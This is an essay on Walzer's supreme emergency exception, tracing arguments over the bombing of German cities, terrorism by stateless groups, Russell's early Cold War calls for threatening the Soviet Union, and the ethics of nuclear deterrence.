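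British and American bombers destroyed Dresden in February 1945. The city had virtually no important war industry, but it had a railway junction behind the German front, and Stalin had asked for attacks on such places. In January Churchill had asked the air staff which large cities in eastern Germany would make attractive targets. The Soviets had also mistakenly reported that German armoured divisions were passing through Dresden. Harmon finds these reasons genuine but far too weak to justify burning a town of 600,000 inhabitants, along with refugees and Allied prisoners of war. He adds that Harris was working through a list of 58 cities that included Dresden. In 1977 Walzer put the number of dead at about 100,000, but a commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that the raids killed up to 25,000 people.

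After a war correspondent described the attack as deliberate terror bombing, an MP read the report aloud in the House of Commons. In March 1945 Churchill drafted a minute to his chiefs of staff, saying it was time to review the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Portal objected that the purpose had always been to destroy industry and transport. Churchill withdrew the minute and sent a milder one, which stressed how foolish it was to ruin a country the Allies would soon have to run. This version, which took effect, appealed to Britain's convenience rather than the rights of the people being bombed. The policy then changed. The withdrawn draft is the closest Churchill came during the war to admitting in writing what the bombing was for.

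After the war the government declined to honour Harris, and Bellamy notes that Walzer approved. A theory of dirty hands holds that a nation that has had to do something terrible should find a way to mark it as a wrong. But Churchill and the Cabinet had approved the policy Harris carried out, so it was strange to blame him and not the prime minister.

The longest-lasting objection from this history is that emergency measures outlive the emergency. By 1942 Britain had built a large bomber force, trained its crews at great expense, appointed a commander who believed in the work and promised results to an ally. All of this remained when the danger receded. Walzer adds that the raids became the precedent for the American firebombing of Tokyo and then for the use of atomic bombs on Japan, which he thinks never threatened the world as Germany had. He can reply that his doctrine rules out all of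 Britain's city bombing after the summer of 1942, so the fault lies with the people who ignored its limits. But if leaders who claim the exception usually keep using it after the emergency has passed, the deaths that follow count against allowing it at all, and in this case most of the deaths came after that point.

A single case cannot show that leaders usually behave like this. The bombing may not even be a clear example, because senior airmen had favoured attacks on civilian morale since 1918 and might have attempted them in any long war. If so, the emergency was more an opportunity to carry out the policy than its cause. That is still a problem for the doctrine's defenders, because it means that people who already favour a weapon will be among the first to claim that only it can avert disaster. Walzer is clear about when the permission to kill civilians ends, but he does not say who should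 withdraw it, which in 1942 would have had to be Churchill.

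## Groups without a state that claim the same exception

Walzer developed his exception for governments at war, but people without a government of their own can also face massacre, and armed groups that attack civilians sometimes make the argument he made for Britain. Bertram (2005), in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, discussed one example. The Muslim cleric Yusuf al-Qaradawi had told British television that suicide bombings of Israelis were permissible because the Palestinians had no other way to confront their enemies. The British writer Oliver Kamm called him an evil man for this and cited Walzer in support. Bertram thought Kamm was right to dispute Qaradawi's facts. But Kamm meant his verdict to hold even if those facts were correct, and Bertram doubted that anyone who accepts Walzer's exception could consistently say that.

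### Walzer on terrorism

Walzer defines terrorism as the random killing of innocent people in the hope of creating pervasive fear. He counts civilians as innocent if they are disengaged from the fighting, whether they support the war or oppose it. He thinks terrorists not only murder their victims but, by choosing them for belonging to a group, also threaten the whole group with removal or subjection. A just war has to end with both peoples still existing and able to live together, and terrorists who kill at random signal that one of those peoples has no place in the peace.

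In an essay on the excuses people make for terrorism, Walzer argued that groups without a state can never justify or excuse it. On Primoratz's account of the argument, a group in a liberal democracy does not need terrorism because it can press its grievances peacefully, and a group under a totalitarian regime cannot succeed with it because such regimes are immune to resistance. The claim about democracies depends on the aggrieved people being able to vote, which people under a democracy's military occupation usually cannot do. The claim about totalitarian regimes is awkward for Walzer because the only campaign against civilians he defends is Britain's bombing of Nazi Germany. He could answer that a secret police can crush a country's own subjects but not a foreign air force, but then a rebel army would also qualify for the exception if it were strong enough.

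Walzer softened his position when he reprinted the essay in 2004. As Primoratz notes, he added that terrorism by a group without a state might be justified against a threat of genocide, although he thought no recent campaign had faced one. He has also said he could imagine excusing attacks by Jewish militants on German civilians in the 1940s if the attacks had been likely to stop the murder of the Jews, which he thinks they were not. He thus concedes that a people need not have a state to fall under the exception. It is odd, though, that he offers the militants only an excuse, since he gives Britain a stronger defense and the Jews were in far greater danger.

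Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, a chapter of his book on terrorism, accuses Walzer of inconsistency. If terrorism is the random killing of civilians for a political goal, then Britain's early bombing of German cities was terrorism, and Walzer cannot defend it while condemning terrorism categorically. *Terrorism and the Ethics of War*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports Nathanson's view that only people who oppose attacks on the innocent, whoever the killers and victims are, can credibly condemn terrorism. The reviewer defends Walzer by appealing to dirty hands. In Walzer's account, a leader who orders the bombing remains guilty, which would make no sense if the ban on killing civilians had lapsed.

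That reply preserves Walzer's claim that terrorism is always a wrong, but it doesn't justify his treating states differently from other groups. A guerrilla commander whose people face slaughter could give the same order and bear the same guilt. Nathanson is also right about the practical result, since someone deciding whether to attack civilians wants to know whether to go ahead, and Walzer's answer to the British government in 1940 was yes.

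### Why only states?

In a 2004 article, the Australian philosopher C.A.J. Coady asked why states should have this licence when other groups do not. Walzer's reason is that the survival and freedom of political communities are the highest values of international society, but this favours states only if no other group counts as a political community. Primoratz reports that Coady thinks some insurgent organisations can reasonably claim to act for one. Coady then asks why the exception should be limited to political communities. A huge corporation might claim it because so many livelihoods depend on the company, and so might an individual in desperate danger. The exception is persuasive only because it is supposed to be extremely rare, and each new claimant makes it less rare. Coady concludes that it is better to abolish it for everybody, and Bertram agrees.

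Coady moves too quickly from insurgents to corporations. When a corporation collapses, its employees lose their jobs but not their lives, so its collapse fails the test of gravity. An individual in danger has no authority from a community to kill on its behalf, and can usually save only one life. Someone convinced that AI is about to kill everyone would claim to be saving far more lives, but would have no more authority. These objections do not apply to a people without a state. Its members can be massacred like anyone else, and a movement with broad support may represent them better than the government that rules them.

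Bertram reports that Coady also accuses Walzer of setting two standards of proof, because he is indulgent towards ministers who have to act under uncertainty but gives armed groups no such leeway. There is some reason to be stricter with the groups. A government has officials to check its claims and may have to answer for them to a parliament, whereas a clandestine group answers mainly to itself. But this is only a difference of degree. British ministers concealed the purpose of their bombing from the public, and Walzer himself asks us to picture terrorists sitting around a table, some of them arguing against killing civilians. If the reason for strictness is a lack of accountability, it applies to secretive governments as well as lone attackers.

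Waldron asks whether the supreme emergency exception applies neutrally, so that our enemies could use it too, and whether it requires a threat of extinction to a society or to a whole civilisation. If a threat to a society is enough, an aggressor's people might qualify once the war turns against them, because a country's children may not be massacred even if it started an unjust war. Walzer could reply that his exception is for nations fighting a just war. But he rejects the sliding scale partly because nearly everyone believes their own war is just, and people who believe that will also believe they meet this condition.

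If the exception requires a threat to a civilisation, fewer groups can qualify, but zealots will be especially confident that they do. In an earlier article, which Primoratz quotes, Nathanson observed that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans felt that their civilisation was threatened and that any means of preventing more attacks was justified. He added that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States and Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their own lives. Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud, not proposing a new rule of war. This reading partly reduces the problem because it leaves an enemy no rule to cite, although the enemy could still cite Walzer's reasoning.

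### Primoratz's narrower exception

Primoratz accepts Coady's complaint about states but not his conclusion. He thinks the problem comes from Walzer's loose description of the danger, which covers four things: a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism in which whole peoples are exterminated or enslaved, the same fate for a single people, and a threat to a political community's "survival and freedom".

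He finds the idea of a threat to morality itself unintelligible, since even in Nazi and Soviet camps both prisoners and guards went on thinking about right and wrong. He also rejects the loss of political independence as a justification. Some states have no moral legitimacy, so their disappearance may be an improvement, and he thinks even a legitimate state's loss of independence is not bad enough to justify killing and maiming civilians on a large scale. He leaves out enslavement, a harder case, because people use the word for anything from ancient slavery to Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and because enslaved people can hope to be freed.

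Primoratz holds that only a moral disaster could ever justify deliberately killing civilians. He applies the term to extermination and to the ethnic cleansing of an entire people from its land, a danger Walzer never discusses. He argues that a people needs a homeland to keep up its institutions and way of life, so driving it out ends its continuity almost as effectively as killing it. Because he speaks of peoples and not states, a stateless people can qualify on the same terms as Britain.

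Primoratz is also much stricter than Walzer about evidence. He objects that Walzer's wager accounts for the enormity of the danger but not that of the remedy. He requires very strong reasons to believe both that attacking civilians will avert the disaster and that nothing else will. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Terrorism* (2007, later revised), he says that such cases will be extremely rare, and that "history may not offer a single example". Britain's bombing of German cities does not meet his conditions. Nathanson had pointed out that Britain itself was not threatened with extermination or enslavement, and Primoratz replies that this is a problem for Walzer's example, not for the narrow definition. He calls the bombing an utterly indefensible atrocity.

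Primoratz says that extermination and ethnic cleansing share an enormity and finality that put them in a category of their own. He leaves enslavement off his list of disasters because enslaved people can hope for liberation. But expelled peoples can also hope to return to their lands, and some have. Only extermination is truly final, so he should either add the worst forms of enslavement to the list or drop expulsion.

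The choice matters a great deal for the Palestinians, whose conflict with Israel Primoratz examined in a 2006 case study. About 700,000 Palestinians lost their homes in the 1948 war, and fear of another expulsion has shaped Palestinian politics ever since. Under Walzer's amended view, which mentions only genocide, this fear carries no weight. On Primoratz's view, a threat to drive the whole people from its land would count, but occupation would not, because he holds that foreign rule, however indefensible, is not in itself a moral disaster. His conditions therefore rule out killing civilians to win an independent state, but leave open whether a group could ever kill civilians to stop a mass expulsion.

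Such a group would still have to show that the killing would work. Qaradawi said only that the Palestinians had no other means of confronting their enemies. Even if that were true, it would not show that suicide bombings could stop an expulsion, and they might well make one more likely. Primoratz remarked that history may offer no example, which implies that he did not think any Palestinian campaign had clearly passed both tests.

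The evidence on whether terrorism succeeds is discouraging for stateless groups in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kai Nielsen, a socialist philosopher who judged terrorism by its consequences, thought it had been useful alongside guerrilla warfare in Algeria and South Vietnam. Both were struggles against foreign domination, which Primoratz does not consider grave enough to justify terrorism. But an enemy set on exterminating a people has little reason to stop because some of its own civilians have died. The campaigns that supposedly worked are therefore a poor guide to the cases in which Primoratz would permit terrorism.

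Israelis can invoke the same conditions. Many of them descend from people whom the Nazis tried to exterminate, and some of their enemies have called for the destruction of their state. Since the war began in October 2023, supporters of each side have accused the other of genocide. Walzer's account of terrorism shows how such claims can reinforce each other. If random killing threatens a whole people, a group that kills civilians to avert a disaster gives the other side evidence that it faces one too. The evidence is often weak, because a group may wish to destroy a people without having the power to do so. But frightened people seldom make that distinction, and their retaliation can cause the disaster that the first attack was meant to prevent.

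### Self-defence and the enemy's civilians

Defenders of the exception must still explain why a people in mortal danger, with or without a state, may kill civilians who have done it no harm. The usual explanation is that the civilians' deaths are the lesser evil. The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman argued in 2006 that this does not fit what defenders of the exception believe. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, illustrates the point with a small, decent community that a large and evil state is about to exterminate. The community can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than they would save. Defenders of the exception would normally let the community use them, so their view cannot rest on minimizing the number of innocent deaths.

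Statman thinks self-defence explains this belief better. A person attacked by ten murderers may kill all ten to save one life, because the attackers are responsible for the danger and it is fairer that they bear the harm. Self-defence also explains why the exception does not seem to cover natural dangers. It would be wrong for the United States to deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of people, because the Libyans have not attacked anyone.

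Statman concludes that this explanation fails. If it worked, it would settle the dispute about states against Walzer, since people do not need a government to have a right to defend themselves. But Statman argues that the right to kill an attacker depends on the attacker's responsibility for the threat, and most enemy civilians have none. German citizenship did not make a street cleaner liable to be killed, and it plainly did not make children liable. Even if killing German children had been the only way to save Jews from murder, he says, it would not have been justified. He therefore rejects the attacks that Walzer could imagine excusing, though he does not deny how terrible the danger was.

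Benbaji tries to save the lesser-evil explanation by arguing that some murders are worse than others because the killer believes that the victims have no moral worth and that he is doing good by killing them. Preventing these dehumanising murders could then justify a larger number of killings that do not express such contempt. On this view, the destruction of the small community might be worse than the deaths of two million innocent citizens of the state that threatens it. This argument would help any people facing an enemy like the Nazis, whether or not they had a state. It would not help a people whose enemy respected them as human beings but was willing to kill them for their land, although they would lose just as much. It is also hard to believe that the killer's contempt could outweigh so many extra deaths.

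### Limits on cases and limits on parties

Lund defends Walzer against the charge that the exception contradicts his condemnation of terrorism by groups without a state. He argues that the exception applies only under strict conditions, and that it fits the value Walzer places on political community. Lund is right that the conditions exclude nearly all terrorism, but a nation without a state could still meet them. The value of political community doesn't restrict the exception to states either, since stateless peoples have communities to lose. Lund's defence therefore works best if Walzer gives up any special privilege for states, as his remarks about genocide suggest he largely has.

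Many more groups will claim the exception than are entitled to it. *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009), a thesis, argues that Walzer's reasoning is broad enough that the terrorists he wants to exclude could adopt it. Primoratz replies to this kind of worry that people can misapply any moral rule. False pleas of self-defence do not show that self-defence is wrong. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because courts examine pleas of self-defence, but no court examines a claim of supreme emergency before an attack.

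Nathanson and Coady think this danger is reason enough for an absolute ban. Nathanson argues that a ban without exceptions would do most to reduce the killing in war, because anyone who allows an exception tells the world that attacks on civilians are sometimes justified. He would still partly excuse people who broke the ban in dire peril. Other philosophers who choose rules by their consequences, including Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker, would instead include a rule that allows people to break other rules to prevent a disaster. Nobody has shown which set of rules would save more lives. Many terrorists do not need the exception, because they think their victims are guilty. Bin Laden argued that Americans shared responsibility for their government's acts because they voted and paid taxes. That is a preposterous account of guilt, but abolishing an exception for killing the innocent would not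 restrain someone who believes it.

Primoratz asks whether we could tell a people facing extermination that they must accept their fate because others would abuse the precedent. The question is powerful, but it leaves out the people those others would kill, who are just as innocent and may be more numerous. His own strict standard of proof is a better answer to Coady. Nearly every claim that armed groups have made would fail under it, and so would Britain's. Walzer can limit the exception to a few desperate situations, but not to states, and if he makes it narrow enough to exclude the terrorists he condemns, he probably can no longer justify the bombing he defends. Even then Statman's objection remains, because a street cleaner is no more responsible for his government's genocide than for its other crimes.

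## Nuclear weapons: calls for preventive war and permanent deterrence

Until 1945, people claimed a supreme emergency on behalf of a nation or, at most, a group of nations, but the atomic bomb allowed them to claim one on behalf of civilisation. Between 1945 and 1950, a number of philosophers, scientists and officials argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war, or attack it, before both countries had weapons that could ruin the world. Governments settled instead on deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Walzer defended that threat as a response to a permanent emergency.

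### Hiroshima

President Harry Truman and his advisers defended the 1945 atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way of saving lives, and never claimed that Japan could destroy the United States. Japan had more than two million soldiers ready to resist an invasion, and Truman's advisers thought the fighting might cause a million more American casualties, a figure historians have since disputed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote that nobody in his position could have failed to use a weapon that might save so many lives.

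Walzer replies that this argument is different in kind from the one Britain had in 1940. Britain bombed to prevent what Germany would otherwise do, while the United States bombed to avoid having to invade Japan and go on burning its cities until it surrendered unconditionally. He thinks the Americans needed only to defeat Japan, not conquer it, so they owed its people an attempt at negotiation first. He pays too little attention to China, where Japanese armies were still fighting and any delay would also have cost lives. But those lives depended on how soon the war ended and on what terms, and no people's survival was in doubt. Rawls, who had served in the Pacific as an infantryman, also denied that there was an emergency.

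### Russell's argument for threatening war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but he supported the Second and never held that all wars were wrong. Russell (1945), in *The Bomb and Civilization*, described the destruction of Hiroshima as a scientific triumph combined with "political and moral failure". Within weeks he was arguing that it might be necessary to use the bomb, or at least threaten to use it, to prevent something much worse. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, reconstructs Russell's reasoning as utilitarian. Pieced together from his speeches and articles up to early 1948, Russell's argument runs as follows.

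1. Atomic bombs will become cheaper and far more destructive, and the Soviet Union will have its own within a few years.
2. Two hostile powers with such weapons, and no authority above them, will sooner or later fight a war that destroys civilisation.
3. Only a world government with a monopoly of the decisive weapons can prevent this permanently.
4. The Soviet Union will not accept such an authority through persuasion alone. Russell later cited its rejection of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.
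5. While only the United States has the bomb, a threat of war will probably make the Soviet government give way.
6. If it refuses, the West should fight at once, because the war will be short and one-sided.

Russell set conditions for war in an October 1945 magazine article: peaceful persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government must be democratic, and the result must make future wars less likely. He added that a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".

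The argument compares expected harms. Let *S* be the harm of a one-sided war now and *L* the much greater harm of a two-sided war later. Let *q* be the chance that the Soviet government refuses the ultimatum, and *p* the chance that the later war comes if nobody acts. The threat does less expected harm if *q* × *S* is smaller than *p* × *L*. Russell thought *p* was close to one and *L* close to the end of civilisation, so for him the comparison was hardly in doubt. But this comparison holds only if the early war would work. If there is a chance *r* that a two-sided war comes anyway, the expected harm of the threat also includes *r* × *L*, and because *L* is so large, even a modest *r* can outweigh everything else.

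Russell's argument also challenges the idea that a threat must be imminent to justify force. The war he feared lay years away, but the chance to prevent it with few losses was about to disappear. He could say that anyone who waits until the danger is close will be too late to act. Walzer rejects preventive war, and this argument shows why someone might disagree with him. Its weakness is that any state with a rising rival can use it, by claiming that this is its last chance to act before it becomes the weaker side.

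### What Russell advocated and what he admitted

Historians still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions: calling for war outright, calling for war if the Soviets reject an ultimatum they will probably accept, and calling for war if they reject one they will probably refuse. Perkins finds that Russell made more than a dozen public statements about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948, none of which called for war outright. In December 1947, for example, Russell proposed an alliance that could tell the Russians, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and he was inclined to think they would join.

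He then became less confident that the threat would work. After communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, he still recommended it but did not say whether he expected it to succeed. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. He thought the war would leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but would still be worthwhile, because "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established". This letter is hard to reconcile with his public statements. In January he had written that a war might be short enough to avoid utter ruin, and in November he told pupils at Westminster School in London that it would end fairly swiftly in a Western victory.

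Russell's Westminster talk caused most of the controversy. He said that if Soviet policy did not change, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards with terrible losses, or submit. He ruled out submission and said that the choice between the other two was clear. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered more than fifty years later that Russell had recommended a nuclear strike. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, replies that Lawson forgot that Russell was speaking conditionally. Russell preferred a fourth outcome, in which Western strength persuaded the Soviet government to accept international control. On this view, he proposed a conditional threat to prevent war, as a police officer might threaten a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession without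 wanting anyone executed.

Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, thinks such distinctions make little moral difference. A man who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a polka-dot dress is just as wicked if he expects never to meet one. Stalin would have yielded only to a threat he believed, so the United States would have had to either bluff, which probably would not have worked, or commit itself to mass killing. Russell accepted part of this argument in 1959, when he said that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have his bluff called.

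Lackey's murderer is a poor comparison in one way, because he does not make his resolution to influence anyone, whereas Russell hoped his threat would make the killing unnecessary. Blitz's police officer is a worse comparison, because the officer threatens the suspect, who can avoid the penalty by confessing. An atomic ultimatum to Stalin would have threatened the inhabitants of Moscow and Leningrad, who could do nothing to satisfy it.

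Russell's later accounts added to the confusion. In November 1948 he accurately denied urging immediate war. Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, reports that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, condemned his statements on preventive war by 28 votes to 8. In 1951 Russell conceded in print that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the private letter the following year. When asked on the BBC in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell said that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He also claimed to have completely forgotten his earlier view. In his autobiography, a decade later, he wrote that he had given the advice casually, in one private letter and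 one speech.

That last account is plainly wrong, because Russell had often repeated the advice in public. His biographer Ronald Clark concluded that he was trying to hide a warlike period once he had become a leader of the peace movement. Ray Monk, another biographer, took a similar view and thought that Russell began the concealment to protect his standing with the Labour Party. Perkins defends the early denials as literally true, but suspects that Russell later blurred the dates to distract from the Marseille letter. Blitz blames exasperation and poor memory. Memory can hardly explain everything, since in 1953 Russell referred to the 1951 letter in which he had admitted favouring threats. The narrow denials were defensible, but Russell had recommended an ultimatum backed by atomic bombs and could not reasonably complain that people remembered the threat.

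### The officials and NSC-68

Russell had no power to carry out his proposal, but some people who made similar proposals had influence. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the government on weapons, reportedly asked why, if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it should not do so today. As Blitz notes, von Neumann named no condition the Soviet government could meet to prevent the attack. Perkins also counts secret Pentagon war plans from these years as advocacy of preventive war, but officers routinely plan for wars they do not recommend starting.

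The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It was now too late to attack before the Soviets had a bomb, but there was a new argument for destroying their arsenal while it was still small. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

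His advisers had already considered the option in secret. In April 1950 the National Security Council's strategy paper *NSC 68* set out four courses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, or building up the strength of the non-communist world much faster. It recommended the build-up. Its moral case against war, which Blitz quotes, was partly a prediction about public opinion. Most Americans would support the war once it began, but responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and many people at home and even more abroad would doubt that the war was just. Victory would also make it difficult to build a satisfactory international order. The paper's military objection was that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender or stop its armies from overrunning most of Europe and Asia.

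These reasons do not amount to a principle that attacking first is wrong. The paper deals mainly with how Americans and their allies would feel, and says little about the Russians who would die. It also calls for the United States to be ready, if possible, to strike just before a Soviet attack arrived, so it rejects preventive force but not pre-emptive force. This is close to where just war theory draws the line, although the paper draws it largely on practical grounds.

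### What the advocates predicted and what happened

Russell was right about the weapons. He told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, while Groves was predicting it would take until 1965 or later. He also foresaw the hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952.

He was wrong about nearly everything he expected to follow. In a 1948 article he listed six possible futures. The best, he thought, would be an agreement to divide the world into two zones, and the next best an early war that America won. But he judged a lasting division unlikely and a Soviet return to capitalism highly improbable, and he expected a war. Instead the world was divided, and Soviet communism ended about four decades later. In the early 1950s he still put the odds of war at six to four. The National Security Council expected the Soviet Union to be capable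 of a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. The Soviet Union did acquire a large nuclear arsenal, but it never launched such an attack. Advocates of preventive war had to assume that a hostile government would use its new power, but they had much better evidence that it would gain that power than that it intended to use it.

The United States probably could not have won a quick preventive war against the Soviet Union. According to Lackey, it had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. Nearly half of its strategic bombers failed to take off in exercises in 1947, and none completed its mission as planned in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the next year. A 1949 military study concluded that even a hundred well-placed bombs would not stop the Soviet army from moving west. Lackey thinks a preventive war would have massacred Russian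 civilians and then led to a Soviet occupation of western Europe. The size of the arsenal was a closely guarded secret, so Russell could not have known it. But when someone at Westminster School asked why he expected a quick victory, he said only that people who knew had told him so.

Other policies were available. The American diplomat George Kennan proposed in 1947 that the West patiently contain Soviet expansion, and he warned that open threats could leave the Kremlin unable to back down even when it wanted to. Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's hope for a world government, wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join one. If it refused, the other countries would form the government without it, still aiming to bring it in later. Blitz doubts that Einstein's plan would have persuaded anyone, and he may be right. But containment was a serious alternative, and Russell does not seem to have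 discussed Kennan's case for it. By November 1948, Russell was recommending a stronger Western alliance, which was much closer to containment than to an ultimatum.

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 does not show that the danger was always small. If the risk had been one percent in every year from 1949 to 2026, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 77 years would have been about 46 percent. At two percent a year, it would have been about 21 percent. Survival at these odds would not be surprising, though most people would still consider the odds appalling. There is also a selection effect, since if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to notice that the risk had been high. This effect matters only for the very worst wars, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

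The absence of nuclear war since 1949 does count against the highest estimates of the risk. At ten percent a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been about one in 3,300, so anyone who estimated the risk that high in 1949 was probably mistaken, unless it later fell sharply. Lackey complains that the officials who ran the deterrence system had no rational grounds for thinking the risk was as low as they claimed. Advocates of preventive war likewise had no good evidence that a future war was nearly certain, as it had to be to outweigh the deaths they proposed to cause immediately.

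### Walzer's permanent emergency

Deterrence spares the enemy's civilians while it works, but it depends on a readiness to kill them. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared it to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer thinks this exaggerates the harm to the threatened civilians, who live normal lives and seldom think about the danger. He compares deterrence instead to a state that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Even if nobody died, the officials ready to carry out the threat would have committed themselves to murder. He holds that a government that aims its missiles at cities has done the same.

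Ramsey hoped to defend a more morally acceptable form of deterrence, in which a state aims only at military targets and relies on the enemy's fear of the civilian deaths that would follow as a side effect. Walzer replies that these deaths would deter an enemy only if they were enormous, and that a planner whose strategy depends on them can hardly call them incidental. Walzer also rejects limited nuclear war, because it would kill many of the people it was meant to defend and would very likely escalate.

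Walzer still permits nuclear deterrence, because a country without nuclear weapons cannot defend itself against an enemy willing to use them, and he finds it intolerable that any nation should be at the mercy of such a power. He thinks disarmament by agreement would be better, but neither side can achieve it alone. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", he writes. Under deterrence, states threaten evil in order not to do it, which he considers a bad way of coping with that condition, though there may be no practical alternative. He adds that states relying on deterrence have a duty to look for ways out, and even to take risks to find them.

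This exception is much broader than the one Walzer allowed Britain. His argument about Britain in 1940 depended on the peculiar evil of Nazism. Here he says that the enemy's ideology makes little difference, and that the prospect of losing "values central to our existence as an independent nation-state" is enough to justify deterrence. Shue, who does not count the loss of independence as a supreme emergency, argued in a 2004 essay that liberal principles cannot justify weapons of mass destruction at all. Walzer can answer that nuclear destruction certainly counts as a supreme emergency. But he concedes that a country could avoid destruction by appeasing its enemy or surrendering, so his argument has to rest mostly on the fear of foreign domination. Perhaps his best reply is that Japan had no atomic weapons and Hiroshima was bombed anyway. But that attack came in the middle of a war, and it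 does not show that a country at peace would be attacked if it had no nuclear weapons.

Calling the emergency permanent creates a further difficulty, because the permission it grants then has no end date. Walzer can say that the danger is always imminent, since missiles take about half an hour to arrive and nobody could build a deterrent in that time. That is true, but it makes imminence a feature of the technology rather than of any particular crisis. He could fault Churchill for the later bombing only because the danger to Britain had passed. He also admits that the same reasoning applies to every state with a nuclear adversary, and calls this "the grim logic of nuclear proliferation". An exception meant for one or two desperate cases thus becomes available to a growing number of governments, and each one that uses it gives its neighbours grounds to do the same.

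### The absolutist answer

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that the Western powers had to give up their deterrent immediately, whatever the Soviet Union did. They held that nobody may ever intend to kill the innocent, and that the threat to destroy cities includes that intention. The intention is conditional, and everyone hopes the condition will never arise, but they argued that someone who has decided to kill if provoked has already made a murderous choice.

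The three philosophers considered the reply that deterrence is only a bluff. A president might have privately resolved never to retaliate, but the system also depends on the officers who maintain the missiles and would launch them, and the public policy those officers serve is to retaliate. They also denied that anyone could justify the threat by its consequences, because nobody can measure the loss of freedom under Soviet rule and the deaths in a nuclear war on a single scale. Neither supporters nor opponents of deterrence can therefore prove by calculation that their policy is the lesser evil. The three philosophers thought giving up the weapons might well lead to Soviet domination, and held that the West had to accept this.

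Walzer agrees with most of the absolutists' premises. He too thinks that the intention to carry out the nuclear threat is real and wicked, and he points to the thousands of people trained to act on it. He disagrees with them about whether the rule against such intentions can ever be overridden. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, whose argument Blitz discusses, took a third position, that making a threat can be right if it has the best expected results, even though carrying it out would be wrong. This argument works best for a threat that nobody has to intend to carry out, and the absolutists have a strong case that a nuclear force cannot be run without that intention.

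The absolutists' own view is hardest to accept because, if giving up the deterrent had led to Soviet rule, millions of people who did not share their principles would have suffered under it, including children. An absolutist can reply that the Soviet government would be responsible for its own crimes, and that children on both sides would also die if deterrence failed. Retaliation would then protect nobody. Kennan said that he would not want to retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed millions of Americans. Walzer calls this humane, but thinks that people should probably whisper it if the threat is to keep working.

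### How one precaution led to the next danger

Many of the scientists who urged Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would build one first. Russell, in *Has man a future?* (1961), accepted that a Nazi victory would have been an appalling disaster, but recalled how astonished Allied scientists were to learn that the Germans were nowhere near success. Walzer writes that this discovery, in November 1944, ended the scientists' own supreme emergency. The project continued, by then controlled by politicians and soldiers who had other uses for the bomb. Einstein said that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail.

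The American bomb then gave the Soviet government a strong reason to build its own quickly. The prospect of a Soviet bomb prompted the calls for preventive war, and its arrival led both countries to build hydrogen bombs and threaten each other's cities. At each stage the people responsible could point to a genuine danger, but their response added to the danger facing the other side. This could happen without irrationality or malice because each government assessed the risk of doing nothing more carefully than the risk created by its own response.

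Russell later compared the result to the game of "Chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other. The first to swerve loses face, and both die if neither swerves. As Lackey explains, a driver who knows that his opponent is sensible has a reason to hold his course, so a threat that is rational for each driver can be disastrous when both make it. By then Russell had given up on an ultimatum. The Spectator (1996) connects his change of mind with the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned of "universal death" and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

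The game has since become somewhat safer. Lackey dates the change to the late 1960s, when both sides had weapons, especially on submarines, that could survive a first strike, so neither would gain much by attacking early in a crisis. Russell overlooked this point in favour of deterrence. But the added safety also makes the emergency easier to live with, which weakens the pressure to end it. Walzer's permission for deterrence depends on a willingness to take risks to escape the emergency. The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals far below their 1980s peak, but South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

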